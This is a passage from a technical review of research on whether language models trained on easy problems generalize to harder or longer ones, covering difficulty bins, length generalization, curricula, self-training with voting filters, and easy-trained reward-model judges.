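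A model also has much more room to improve on bin 9, where its starting accuracy is low, than on bin 0. If it already gets 97% of bin 0 right, it can gain at most 3 points there but lose many more. Training that changed answers at random would therefore tend to lower accuracy on the easiest bins and might raise it on the hardest ones. This may explain some of the losses on easy questions after hard training.

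BBH and MMLU-Pro cover many tasks or subjects, so poor transfer between their easy and hard bins may be due to a change of task rather than difficulty. For example, one of the easiest BBH questions is to evaluate "(not True) and True and False". The easy bins may contain many logic questions like this one, while the hard bins contain other tasks. Testing this would require separate bins for each task or subject.

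Training only on the hardest multiple-choice questions may also teach a model to avoid the option it would normally choose. Most models get these questions wrong, perhaps often because a wrong option looks right. Avoiding its first choice would help the model on other hard questions but hurt it on easy ones, where that choice is nearly always correct. Nobody has tested this explanation, but it would account for the losses seen on BBH.

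### Losses that may not come from difficulty

Fine-tuning can reduce accuracy even when the training and test problems are equally difficult. When Kordi and colleagues trained on MATH's own answers or worked solutions, every model did significantly worse than zero-shot, presumably because the dataset's solutions disrupted an effective way of writing solutions that the models had already learned. They therefore had Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B write new solutions, and trained the models in each family on the correct ones.

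This repair may have introduced a new difference between the bins. The researchers replaced a solution only when a model produced a correct one. The models probably failed more often on the hardest problems, so those bins may have kept more of the original, harmful solutions. Training on them could then look worse because of how the solutions were written.

The limit of 256 tokens per answer could also have affected the maths results, since many solutions to competition problems are longer than that. A model that reasons at length may fail zero-shot because it reaches the limit before it finishes. The worked solutions in GSM8K are short, so training on any bin may teach the model to finish within the limit. This could explain why training on one GSM8K bin helped the Qwen2.5 models on the others. Repeating the test with a higher limit would show how much of the gain remains.

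Training the same models on equal-sized random samples of questions would help separate these effects from difficulty. If random samples also lowered accuracy on easy questions, the answer style or the fine-tuning settings would be the likely cause.

### Do the hardest bins contain more wrong labels?

IRT will tend to put mislabelled questions in the top bins, because even the best models are marked wrong on them. If 1% of a dataset were mislabelled and all those questions ended up in bin 9, they would make up 10% of that bin. Training on that bin would teach the model some false answers, and testing on it would penalise correct ones.

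Mislabelling seems to have little effect on the GSM8K results. Kordi and colleagues found five mislabelled questions in the hardest bin, which could change a score on that bin by at most about 4 points. They found no systematic mislabelling in the hardest bins of the other datasets either, but they give no counts. The missing counts matter most for MMLU-Pro, which provides the clearest evidence of fading transfer. However, its results got worse from bin 5 upwards, and wrong labels concentrated in the last bin or two would not explain a decline that starts in the middle.

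### Why easy data can match hard data and still not help

Kordi and colleagues compare each trained model with the same model zero-shot. Hase and colleagues instead use the supervision gap recovered (SGR) as their main result, comparing the gain from easy data with the gain from hard data. Most of their results came from a model without instruction tuning, which a few examples of the task could improve a lot.

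The invented numbers below show how much the starting point matters. Both models end up with the same accuracy on hard questions after each kind of training.

| Model | Zero-shot | After easy training | After hard training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 30% | 38% | 40% |
| Instruction-tuned | 39% | 38% | 40% |

The first model has an SGR of 80%. For the second, training on easy data lowers accuracy by 1 point and training on hard data raises it by 1. Easy data therefore looks like a good substitute for hard data with the first model and a failure with the second, although the two models perform identically after the same training.

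Hase and colleagues found their strongest evidence for easy data on ARC, where easy examples helped about as much as hard ones. Kordi and colleagues found almost no gain on ARC from any difficulty bin. Their models' instruction tuning may already have brought out the ability that the examples elicited in the earlier study. If so, both results are correct, and the difficulty of the training data hardly matters on ARC.

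The results on MMLU-Pro are harder to reconcile with the earlier study. Training on the easiest bin worked well on questions of similar difficulty but poorly on hard ones, so the model learned something from the easy questions that did not transfer. The figure directly comparable to the earlier ratio is the gain on bin 9 from training on bin 0, divided by the gain on bin 9 from training on bin 8.

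Kordi and colleagues expect their findings to hold for larger models because the pattern was similar across models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. But the main model in the earlier study had 70 billion, and the best current models are far more capable than those in either study.

### A similar pattern with a different baseline

Ding and colleagues had already found that transfer was best when training and test problems were similarly difficult. They divided the training data into seven difficulty bins and trained one model on each. They also trained a model on an equal-sized random sample from all difficulties and subtracted its score from the other models' scores. Unlike the comparison with zero-shot, this controls for some of the general effects of fine-tuning, such as learning the answer format.

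Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5-Turbo on GSM8K and on contest maths problems, and a small GPT-2 model on chess puzzles. The contest problems vary widely in difficulty. An easy one is to find how many cupcakes two people can frost in five minutes, given how fast each works. A hard one is to find the largest number of different integers a 16-by-16 table can contain if no row or column has more than four different integers.

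In all three cases, they describe a "generalization ridge" along the diagonal, where training on similar problems had the greatest advantage over mixed training. On both maths datasets, however, GPT-3.5-Turbo models trained on harder problems generalized much worse than the one trained on a mixture.

These results weaken one objection to earlier studies. The diagonal pattern appeared even though the difficulty ratings for the contest problems and chess puzzles came from human results. The pattern can therefore appear with human-based ratings if they rest on detailed data about who solved what, which is a much finer measure than grade level or answer length.

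In chess, the benefit of training extended further across difficulty levels. Ding and colleagues point out that the chess model was smaller and had a vocabulary designed for chess moves. It had also learned from many real games before training on the puzzles. Chess also had more training data, where a seventh of the set is about 10,000 puzzles, compared with about 425 problems for contest maths. Any of these differences could explain the broader transfer.

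Each dataset's chart is based on only eight models, one per bin and one for the random sample. The researchers interpolated between bins, so the ridge looks smoother than the data behind it. An unusually good or bad random sample would also shift the scores of all seven other models.

### Does hard training help on easy problems?

People who can solve a hard problem can usually solve an easier version of it, but language models are less consistent. *Can Large Language Models Always Solve Easy Problems if They Can Solve Harder Ones?* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 732 pairs of questions in maths, programming and following instructions. Each hard question adds something to an easy one. For example, an easy question asks how many bedrooms there are in two houses with three bedrooms each. The hard version adds that each bedroom has two windows and asks for the total number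 of windows.

This design avoids much of the uncertainty about difficulty, because the hard question requires every step of the easy one plus at least one more. GPT-4 wrote the hard versions, and human annotators chose and corrected them.

The researchers measured consistency as the probability that a model solves the easy question, given that it has solved the hard one. If a is the probability of solving an easy question and b the probability of solving its harder version, then over all pairs

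consistency = sum of (a × b) / sum of b

GPT-4 Turbo scored 96.8% in maths and 88.1% in programming, while Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 57.9% in maths. Even GPT-4 sometimes did better on the hard version of a question than on the easy one. In one case, the easy question included irrelevant information, and the model reached the right answer but then took an unnecessary extra step. In another, it counted from day 1 instead of day 0.

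To see how training affects consistency, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 2,500 GSM8K problems and varied the share of hard ones, which they defined by the number of reasoning steps. They trained on each mixture three times. Consistency generally rose with the share of hard problems, but the best mixture was 80% hard and 20% easy. Prompts with one to four hard examples also gave higher consistency than prompts with easy ones.

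A model's consistency score can rise because it gets worse at hard questions, even if it gets no better at easy ones. Suppose a model solves two easy questions 90% and 50% of the time, and their harder versions 80% and 20% of the time. Its consistency is (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2), or 82%. If it then stops solving the second hard question and its other success rates stay the same, its consistency rises to 0.72 / 0.8, or 90%.

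Yang and colleagues also calculated a relative score, which adjusts for the model's accuracy. It is 0% when consistency equals the model's average accuracy on easy questions and 100% when consistency reaches an estimated maximum. In programming, GPT-4 Turbo had an easy accuracy of 85.5%, a consistency of 88.1% and an estimated maximum of 93.0%, giving a relative score of about 35%. This score also generally rose with more hard training data, so changes in overall accuracy are unlikely to explain the whole effect. But neither score shows whether hard training made the model more accurate on easy questions than easy training did.

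The finding could be consistent with the losses on BBH. All the training problems came from GSM8K, so even the hard ones were school word problems that needed a few more steps. BBH's easiest and hardest bins may have much less in common with each other.

Kordi and colleagues recommend testing models at every level of difficulty. Because transfer to easier questions is weak, they conclude that good results on a test of only very hard problems, such as Humanity's Last Exam, do not guarantee good results on easy ones.

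### What happens when hard problems replace easier ones

Developers are more likely to increase the share of hard problems in training than to train only on them. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested this approach in *BeyondBench*, using problems generated by a computer program. The easy problems involve tasks such as arithmetic and sorting, the medium ones involve finding the next number in a sequence, and the hard ones include Sudoku and other puzzles that require searching through many possibilities. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on two mixtures and tested it on newly generated problems.

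| Training mix (easy : medium : hard) | Easy tests | Medium tests | Hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 30.3% | 16.4% |
| 33 : 33 : 33 | 89.2% | 68.4% | 28.6% |
| 26 : 18 : 56 | 79.8% | 59.4% | 31.2% |

Compared with the balanced mixture, the extra hard problems raised accuracy on hard tests by only 2.6 points and lowered it by about 9 points on both easy and medium tests. The model still did far better on easy tests than it had before training.

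Srivastava and colleagues take this as a sign that reasoning skills do not transfer across difficulty levels. The experiment only weakly supports that, because the levels contain different tasks. Practising Sudoku might not help with sorting even if the two were equally difficult.

Having fewer easy problems may not fully explain the 9-point loss on easy tests either. If both mixtures were the same size, the second contained about a fifth fewer easy problems. In a separate experiment, cutting the whole training set by a fifth lowered this model's overall accuracy by only 0.6 points. Training on hard puzzles may therefore have interfered with the easier tasks. But the comparison covers one model, and the paper's figures are not fully consistent. The three scores after balanced training average 62.1%, while the paper reports an overall accuracy of 57.4%.

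### Reinforcement learning on hard problems

Training on hard problems seems to carry over to easier ones more readily in reinforcement learning. When Pikus and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the hardest tenth of GSM8K problems, its accuracy on the whole test set rose by 34.2 points. The hardest tenth of the test questions can account for at most 10 of those points, so at least 24 came from easier questions. Much of the gain may come from better formatting.

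Yadav and colleagues found a similar result for one model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. It scored 75.8% on the easiest level of MATH after training on all five levels, about 5 points higher than the 70.9% it scored after training on levels 1 to 3 only. However, training on levels 1 to 3 took only about 45% as many steps, so the longer training, rather than the harder problems, may have produced the gain.

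## Does training on short problems teach a model to solve longer ones?

Models trained on short problems can usually solve slightly longer ones, but their accuracy falls as the problems grow. They can solve even longer problems when a pretrained model writes out its steps and learns by reinforcement, or when a model trains repeatedly on problems slightly longer than the last. Including short problems in the training data seems to matter more than putting them first.

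In these experiments, a harder problem has more steps of the same kind, such as more digits to add or more moves to plan. Researchers can set the difficulty exactly instead of estimating it from how people or models perform. A program usually generates the problems, so the model is unlikely to have memorized the answers. The question matters in practice because long examples are scarce. In fields such as theorem proving, the number of available problems drops rapidly as length increases, according to *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022).

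### A procedure or a pattern

Suppose a model must plan a robot's route through a building, and every route in its training data takes three moves. The model could learn to move the robot to the neighbouring room closest to the goal, and repeat this until the robot arrives. Or it could learn to find a room next to the start and a room next to the goal that connect to each other, and list them in order. Both methods solve every three-move problem, so you can't tell from training accuracy which one the model learned. On a five-move problem, the first method works with two more repetitions, but the second fails because no such pair of rooms exists.

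A model that has learned the right procedure can still be less accurate on longer problems because small errors add up, so falling accuracy does not prove that it learned only a pattern. If each step is correct 98% of the time, the whole answer is correct 94% of the time with three steps, 90% with five and 13% with a hundred. If accuracy falls faster than this, the model has a further problem.

Models trained on short problems may fail on longer ones because they can't do enough computation. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so if it must answer at once, it can't apply more layers to a longer problem. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) avoided this limit in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* by using recurrent networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly. They trained the networks on easy problems with a few repetitions,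 then allowed more repetitions on harder ones. The extra repetitions helped networks trained on small mazes solve larger ones, and produced similar gains on running sums of binary digits and on chess puzzles. These were not language models, but *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) applies the same idea to transformers, with a number of repetitions that depends on the length of the problem.

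### New maps and longer routes

In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that can find short routes can also find long ones. They trained small transformers from scratch, first on random walks through several grid maps and then on shortest routes through one map with 2,000 locations. Given a start and an end, each model had to write the moves (north, south, east or west) without reasoning first.

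The model succeeded more than 90% of the time on maps where it had not been trained to find shortest routes, provided the routes were no longer than those in training. Its training did include random walks on these maps, which showed which locations were connected. Variety in the training questions also helped: with a small training set, using a different pair of locations for every example gave 94% success on new maps, compared with 82% for fewer pairs with 32 alternative routes each.

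The model succeeded far less often on longer routes, even on the training map. To find out why, the researchers split each long route into two halves short enough to fall within the training range and tested the model on each half.

| | Routes of 21–30 moves | Routes of 31–40 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Whole route correct | 77.4% | 53.0% |
| Both halves correct when tested separately | 84.6% | 79.6% |
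| Whole route correct, given that both halves were | 81.1% | 58.9% |

Most of the decline comes from the last row. If that figure had stayed at 81.1%, the model would have completed about 71% of the longer routes instead of 53%. The model therefore often fails to join two pieces that it can solve separately. It would complete about 80% of the longest routes if someone supplied the midpoint.

Tong and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning made training more stable but never beat the best supervised fine-tuning. More elaborate ways of generating answers improved scores but didn't fix the failure on long routes. The model needed some slightly longer examples in training to solve longer routes. These results may not apply to large pretrained models that reason in writing before they answer.

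### Training on the model's own answers

If a model can solve problems slightly longer than those it trained on, its answers could be used to train it further. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) tried this with a transformer of only 14 million parameters. They first trained it on 2 million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits. In each later round, the model answered 50,000 sums with numbers one digit longer, and the researchers added its answers, including the mistakes, to its training data. The model could eventually add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

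Unlike the usual easy-to-hard experiment, this method trains the model on the harder problems, but without giving it the correct answers. It would therefore save the cost of labelling hard problems, but someone must still be able to produce them and arrange them in small steps of difficulty.

The sums were written backwards, with the units first. This makes addition much easier for a transformer because each digit of the answer depends only on two digits and a carry. In the normal order, the first digit of the answer can depend on carries from every later column. When training began with 10-digit numbers in the normal order, using unfiltered answers made it collapse after a few rounds. Mistakes in one round's data made the next round's data worse, which Lee and colleagues call an "error avalanche".

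The researchers prevented the collapse without using any correct answers. They discarded answers much shorter than the longest in the same batch, because the model tends to leave out digits or steps on problems that are too long, as one would expect if it had partly learned a fixed pattern. With this filter, accuracy stayed above 98% on sums of up to 70 digits.

Multiplication also required filtering answers by vote, so the researchers trained five copies of the model from different random starting points and kept an answer only if at least four agreed. Copies trained on numbers of up to five digits averaged 31% accuracy when multiplying a five-digit number by a six-digit one, but 93.3% of the answers that passed the vote were correct. With both filters, the model learned to multiply nine-digit numbers almost perfectly after 31 rounds. Without them, it multiplied six-digit numbers correctly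 only 13.7% of the time after seven rounds.

In mazes, the model started with routes of up to 9 steps and reached about 30 when three copies of the model had to agree on an answer. This voting worked about as well as a program that checked whether each move was legal. However, every maze in this experiment had 30 locations, so longer routes left fewer locations for wrong turns. A 9-step route leaves 20 locations off the path, while a 25-step route leaves 4. The mazes may therefore have become less difficult than the increase in steps suggests. When the researchers ran a separate test with 9-step routes in larger mazes, voting again kept the training data almost free of errors.

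The method works only if the model can already solve slightly harder problems. It failed on multiplication without written intermediate steps because the model could not do this. Voting also fails if the copies make the same mistake, and the model tended to repeat errors it had trained on. Pretrained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters progressed faster than the small model, though, and models in later rounds tolerated more errors in their data.

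### Reinforcement learning on short problems

Pretrained models that write out their reasoning have done better on longer problems after reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* describes an experiment with chains of arithmetic facts, such as how many apples each person has compared with the one before. The experiment used GRPO to train models on problems of one to five steps. The table shows their accuracy on longer problems before and after training. The last column shows results for models that saw the training problems in order of length instead of random order.

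| Model | 6 steps | 10 steps | 11–18 steps | 11–18 steps, sorted training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% → 87% | 5% → 60% | 3% → 27% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70% → 98% | 62% → 94% | 44% → 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59% → 81% | 33% → 53% | 20% → 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 94% → 95% | 83% → 88% | 69% → 75% | 76% |

The larger Llama model behaves much as if it had learned a reliable procedure. After training, it solved 98% of five-step problems, which implies an accuracy of about 99.6% per step. At that rate it should solve 96% of ten-step problems, and it solved 94%. The same calculation predicts 81% on ten-step problems for the smaller Llama model, but it solved only 60%. Its accuracy therefore falls faster than a constant error rate per step would explain.

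Training may also have made the models more likely to use a procedure they had already learned, since all of them could solve some long problems beforehand. Written reasoning probably helped too, because a model can write more steps for a longer problem. Together, these differences could explain why reinforcement learning worked better here than on the shortest-route problems, where the model had to answer immediately and had no pretraining on ordinary text.

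Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions was less reliable, as in the planning study that trained only on small graphs. It sometimes lowered accuracy on the harder problems below the zero-shot score, on problems that combine many quantities in a single step and on logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars.

The number of rotations used to scramble a Rubik's Cube is another precise measure of difficulty. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a 2×2 cube to test a method called SCOUT. A network with roughly 10,000 parameters first learns the puzzle by trial and error. A language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, then learns to imitate that network's solutions and trains further with reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the language model solved cubes with longer scrambles than those in training.

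| Rotations in training | 2 rotations | 3 rotations | 4 rotations | 5 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 31% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | — | 43% | 35% | 19% |
| 3 | — | — | 58% | 45% |

In the main experiment, a model trained on cubes scrambled with two rotations solved 43% of cubes scrambled with three. Before training, the model solved only 4% of cubes with two or three rotations, so it learned something that works on longer scrambles. But training on three rotations worked much better, and the model then solved 90% of three-rotation cubes. Measured from the 4% starting point, training on the shorter scrambles produced 45% of the gain from training on the longer ones.

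The cube is also an easier test of length than the maps, because the model sees the new position after every move. If it starts five moves from the solution and makes two good moves, it faces a familiar three-move problem. Some scrambles may also need fewer moves than their label indicates, if one rotation undoes another. The results therefore show that the model can often return to familiar positions, which is easier than planning five moves ahead.

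### Does it help to start with easy problems?

Short problems could help a model learn longer ones because the model can get rewards from them before it can solve anything harder. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025) proposed E2H Reasoner, a method that starts with easy problems and then phases them out. It sorts the training problems into four levels (trivial, easy, medium and hard) and changes the chance of drawing from each level as training proceeds.

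In the main version, a point x moves along the scale from 0 (trivial) to 3 (hard). The model is most likely to get problems from levels near the point:

x = 3 × (t/T)^β

chance of level k ∝ exp(−(x − k)² / 2σ²)

Here t/T is the share of training completed, β controls how quickly the easy problems fade out, and σ controls how much neighbouring levels mix. With β and σ both at 0.5, x is 1.5 a quarter of the way through training, so nearly all the problems come from the easy and medium levels, in equal numbers. With β at 0.25, x has already passed the medium level by then.

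The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on Blocksworld, Countdown and MATH. In Blocksworld, the model must plan how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and in Countdown, it must combine given numbers to reach a target. The table shows accuracy on hard-level problems.

| Training schedule | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard problems only | 0.0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |
| Equal mixture throughout | 26.3% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
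| One level at a time | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Fast fade (β = 0.25, σ = 0.75) | 32.9% | 18.9% | 47.9% |
| Medium fade (β = 0.5, σ = 0.5) | 10.5% | 41.0% | 48.7% |
| Slow fade (β = 0.75, σ = 0.25) | 2.0% | 17.1% | 46.7% |

Easy problems were essential on Blocksworld. After training only on hard problems, the model solved no problems at any level. After training on a mixture of easy, medium and hard problems, it still solved no hard ones; it needed trivial problems in the mixture too. The best training schedules also improved accuracy on problems harder than any in training. On Countdown, for example, accuracy on these problems rose from 9.2% with the equal mixture to 19.2%.

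The evidence for fading out easy problems is weaker. Parashar and colleagues tried three settings and, in their main comparison, reported the best one for each task. The best setting for Countdown did much worse than the equal mixture on Blocksworld, and the best one for Blocksworld hardly helped on Countdown. Another schedule, which shifts gradually from easy to hard along a cosine curve, scored zero on hard Blocksworld problems. Elsewhere in the paper, what appears to be the same equal mixture scores 21.1% on hard Blocksworld problems instead of 26.3%, a difference nearly as large as the fast schedule's lead.

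*Rethinking Easy-to-Hard* reports no consistent benefit from ordering the training examples. It compared random order with four other schedules, including easy to hard and hard to easy, using the same number of training updates for each. Accuracy differed little between schedules, for both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning. In the arithmetic results above, sorted training was never more than 2 points better than random order on the longest problems.

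The two findings are compatible if order matters mainly when rewards are scarce. On the arithmetic chains, even the weakest model could already solve 39% of five-step problems, the longest in its training set. On Blocksworld, Qwen solved 4% of the trivial problems and none of the others. Training in random order also includes easy problems from the start, so it can provide early rewards without a schedule.

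E2H Reasoner changes how much the model trains on each level as well as the order of the levels. With β at 0.25, the point x is closest to the hard level for about 52% of training, whereas hard problems make up 25% of an equal mixture. Some of the gain may come from the extra training on hard problems. Training on the same overall mixture in random order would separate the two effects.

### What the theory proves about mixed difficulty

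A mathematical result helps explain why including easy problems could matter more than their order. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which a model follows a chain of k links. Each link combines a rule given in the problem with a hidden rule that the model must learn. For example, a model told that John is a quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday can work out when John plays only if it has learned that quarterbacks play football.

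In the formal version, each rule is a permutation, which pairs each of N items with another item or with itself. If σ stands for the given rules and π for the hidden ones, the answer for a starting item x is

f(x) = σₖ(πₖ(… σ₁(π₁(x)) …))

A transformer can represent this task for k links with only log₂ k + 1 layers, or five layers for 16 links. The first layer follows one link, and each later layer doubles the length by joining two equal chains from the layer before. The difficulty is learning these layers from examples.

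The researchers proved that training only on full-length chains requires data or computation that grows exponentially with k. The proof covers methods that learn from averages over the data, a standard way of modelling gradient-based training. A partly correct solution gives almost no signal on full-length chains, so the model cannot improve gradually. When training also includes chains of 1, 2, 4 and so on up to k links, the number of examples needed grows roughly as k⁴N⁶. Doubling the chain length then multiplies the requirement by about 16, whereas it would square an exponential requirement.

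The proof covers both training in order of length and training on all lengths at once. When the lengths are mixed, a later layer receives almost no useful training signal until the layer before it works, so the model still learns the short chains first. This is consistent with the findings that sorting made little difference on the arithmetic chains and that training only on hard problems failed on Blocksworld.

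The training data in the proof include chains of the full length k, so the proof does not show that a model can solve chains longer than those it trained on. The proof also assumes a simplified transformer, with some weights fixed in advance to suit the task. In a small experiment, however, a more standard transformer learned four-link chains from a mixture of one-, two- and four-link chains, but failed when trained only on four-link chains, as expected.

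### When a curriculum helps a model teach itself

*A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) analyses training in which a model answers questions, a checker keeps the correct answers, and the model then trains on them. Unlike the voting method, this requires a way to tell which answers are correct. A better model produces more correct answers, which gives it more data for the next round.

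If a is the model's current accuracy and n is the number of questions per round, about n × a answers pass the check. Leaving out a small correction for chance, the theory guarantees that, with high probability,

next accuracy ≥ 1 − γ − C/√(n × a)

where γ is the share of questions that are unusually hard for the model, and C is a constant that depends on the model and on how certain the guarantee must be.

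With invented values of γ = 0, C = 10 and n = 2,400, a model that starts at 30% accuracy is guaranteed to reach 63% after one round, 74% after two and 76% after three, levelling off at about 77%. A model that starts at 4% has no guarantee, because too few answers pass the check. One that starts at 90% is guaranteed only 78%, so the theory does not rule out a decline. This form of training should therefore work best at moderate difficulty, and more questions per round should help.

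Experiments partly confirmed this. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B rose from 27.5% to 30.7% after three rounds with 2,400 questions each, but fell to 23.5% with 600 per round. The larger Qwen3-32B lost 1.2 points on a set of easy maths questions, where it had started at 97.9%.

Liu and colleagues compared an easy-to-hard schedule with an equal mixture of several difficulty levels in every round. They proved that the schedule has a higher guaranteed minimum accuracy when there are enough questions and the difficulty rises in moderate, predictable steps. If the steps are too large, the model produces too few correct answers when it reaches the next level. But a higher guaranteed minimum does not ensure higher actual accuracy. The proof also assumes that the levels keep the same order of difficulty for the model throughout training.

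The benefit varied widely in practice. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on ten types of maths question, moving from easy to medium to hard over three rounds. Compared with the equal mixture, this schedule raised accuracy by 10.6 points on questions involving several additions and subtractions, but lowered it on four of the ten types, by as much as 6.6 points on finding the nearest whole-number root. These results probably overstate a schedule's typical gains and losses, because the researchers left out question types whose levels differed little in difficulty or whose results hardly changed with the schedule. A less strict schedule, which drew about 87% of each round's problems from the current level and the rest from the other two, raised the gain on the addition and subtraction questions to 17.1 points.

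## Does a judge trained on easy problems carry over better than a solver?

A judge (a model that scores solutions) trained only on easy problems can help a solver (the model that writes the solutions) answer harder ones. But the main study of the question does not show that judges carry over to harder problems better than solvers do. In later tests, judges became less reliable on harder problems and missed more mistakes when the solver was strong.

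### Why checking might be easier than solving

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, a Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Finding one in a large network can take a very long search, but checking a proposed route only requires following it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that a model can learn to verify answers without learning to produce them.

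If this is also true of mathematics, developers could train a judge on easy problems, whose answers they know, and use it to pick out good solutions to hard ones. This might work because a solution to a hard problem consists of smaller steps that a judge can check one at a time, and many of those steps may resemble ones in easier solutions. Sun and colleagues tested this idea in their 2024 study of competition problems.

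Researchers usually call such judges reward models. An outcome reward model predicts whether the final answer is right, and a process reward model predicts whether each step is. People can label the steps, as they did for the PRM800K dataset, or a program can estimate the labels by having a model continue from each step and counting how often it reaches the right answer. Sun and colleagues also trained a combined model on both kinds of data. They tested all three models on balanced sets, where guessing would score 50%.

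| Judge | Accuracy on steps | Accuracy on final answers |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 64.3% | 71.7% |
| Process | 80.4% | 63.5% |
| Combined | 79.8% | 74.4% |

### How a judge chooses an answer

The simplest way to use a judge is to have the solver write many solutions and let the scores help decide between them. Suppose a solver writes six solutions to a problem:

| Final answer | Scores from the judge | Votes | Total score |
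|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 15 | 0.6, 0.5 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

Majority voting doesn't use the scores and picks 12. Best-of-n selection takes the solution with the highest score, so it picks 20. Weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and picks 15. Best-of-n is the riskier of the two methods that use a judge, because one badly overrated solution is enough to produce a wrong answer.

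A process reward model scores every step, so the researchers had to combine the step scores into one score per solution. Multiplying them generally worked well for weighted voting, and taking the lowest worked well for best-of-n.

In one example, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel down a hallway, and the solver must find the hallway's length. The correct answer, 10 metres, got 99 votes, but 139 solutions mixed up the units and answered 36, so majority voting got the problem wrong. The judge's scores added up to 23.7 for the correct answer and 11.3 for the wrong one, so weighted voting got it right.

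### Solvers trained on easy problems did well too

The study used MATH, counting levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. The solvers and judges were 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of Llemma, a model with extra pretraining on mathematics. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the solvers on solutions written by GPT-4 (from PRM800K) or ChatGPT (from MetaMath), then tested them on 500 problems from all five levels. The table shows the 7-billion-parameter solver's accuracy when it wrote one solution per problem.

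| Fine-tuning problems | PRM800K, all tests | PRM800K, hard tests | MetaMath, all tests | MetaMath, hard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–5 | 20.6% | 9.9% | 31.4% | 13.7% |
| Levels 1–3 | 19.8% | 12.2% | 30.0% | 14.9% |
| Levels 4–5 | 18.4% | 13.0% | 30.4% | 15.3% |

Judging by the percentages, the test had 262 hard problems, so one percentage point is two or three problems. With PRM800K, the solver trained on hard data solved 34 of them, the one trained on easy data solved 32, and the one trained on everything solved 26. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so even the lower score of the solver trained on everything could be due to chance.

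Easy data was therefore about as good as hard data for solving hard problems. The largest gap was for the 34-billion-parameter solver trained on MetaMath, which scored 35.4% on the whole test after training on all levels and 32.2% after training on only the easy ones. With PRM800K, the difference was less than a percentage point. Sun and colleagues suggest that the PRM800K solutions were lower in quality and may have taught the solver only the format of the task. If so, their difficulty would hardly matter, which fits the elicitation account.

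### What the judge added

With PRM800K, the 34-billion-parameter solver trained on easy problems scored 24.8% with one solution per problem and 46.0% with a majority vote among 256. The best result with an easy-trained judge was 52.5%, using 1,024 solutions per problem. These scores cover all five difficulty levels.

Weighted voting beat majority voting by more on hard problems than on easy ones. Sun and colleagues concluded from this that judges generalize from easy to hard better than solvers do. But the gain may have been larger only because majority voting already solves many of the easy problems, which leaves more room for improvement on the hard ones.

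The voting experiments also can't settle whether judges carry over better than solvers, because every judge trained on easy data. Without a judge trained on hard problems, we can't calculate the supervision gap recovered (SGR) or tell how much a judge loses by training only on easy ones. Solvers trained on easy problems were compared with solvers trained on hard ones, and they performed only slightly worse.

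The results are still encouraging for supervising a model with a weaker one, because a 7-billion-parameter judge improved the answers of the 34-billion-parameter solver. The benefit was greatest in algebra and precalculus and smallest in counting and probability.

A programming experiment gives a better idea of how well a judge carries over. Sun and colleagues trained Code Llama solvers and outcome reward models on the introductory problems in the APPS dataset, then tested them on harder ones from job interviews and competitions. The table shows how often the 34-billion-parameter solver's program passed every test.

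| Solver and selection method | Introductory (100 problems) | Interview (300) | Competition (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all levels, one program | 22.0% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| Trained on introductory problems, one program | 21.0% | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| Same solver, judge picks from 16 | 30.0% | 10.7% | 3.0% |
| Same solver, perfect judge picks from 16 | 44.0% | 18.3% | 8.0% |

The last row shows the best result any judge could achieve by choosing from 16 programs. A randomly sampled program passed on 19% of introductory problems and 5.3% of interview problems. The judge achieved 44% of the possible gain over random sampling on introductory problems and 42% on interview problems, so it seems to have been about as useful one level above its training data as at the training level. Competition problems had too few successes to tell whether this continued.

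### Reinforcement learning with easy and hard problems

A judge can also supply rewards for reinforcement learning, even on problems whose answers nobody knows. Sun and colleagues got their best results with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO). Like GRPO, PPO rewards a model for its own successful solutions, but it uses a second network to predict the expected reward instead of averaging rewards over a group of solutions. They started from the 7-billion-parameter solver trained on easy PRM800K problems.

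| RL problems | Source of reward | Easy tests | Hard tests | Hard problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | — | 28.2% | 12.2% | 32 |
| Levels 1–3 | Known answers | 42.0% | 14.1% | 37 |
| Levels 4–5 | Known answers | 34.0% | 9.2% | 24 |
| Levels 1–5 | Known answers | 42.0% | 10.7% | 28 |
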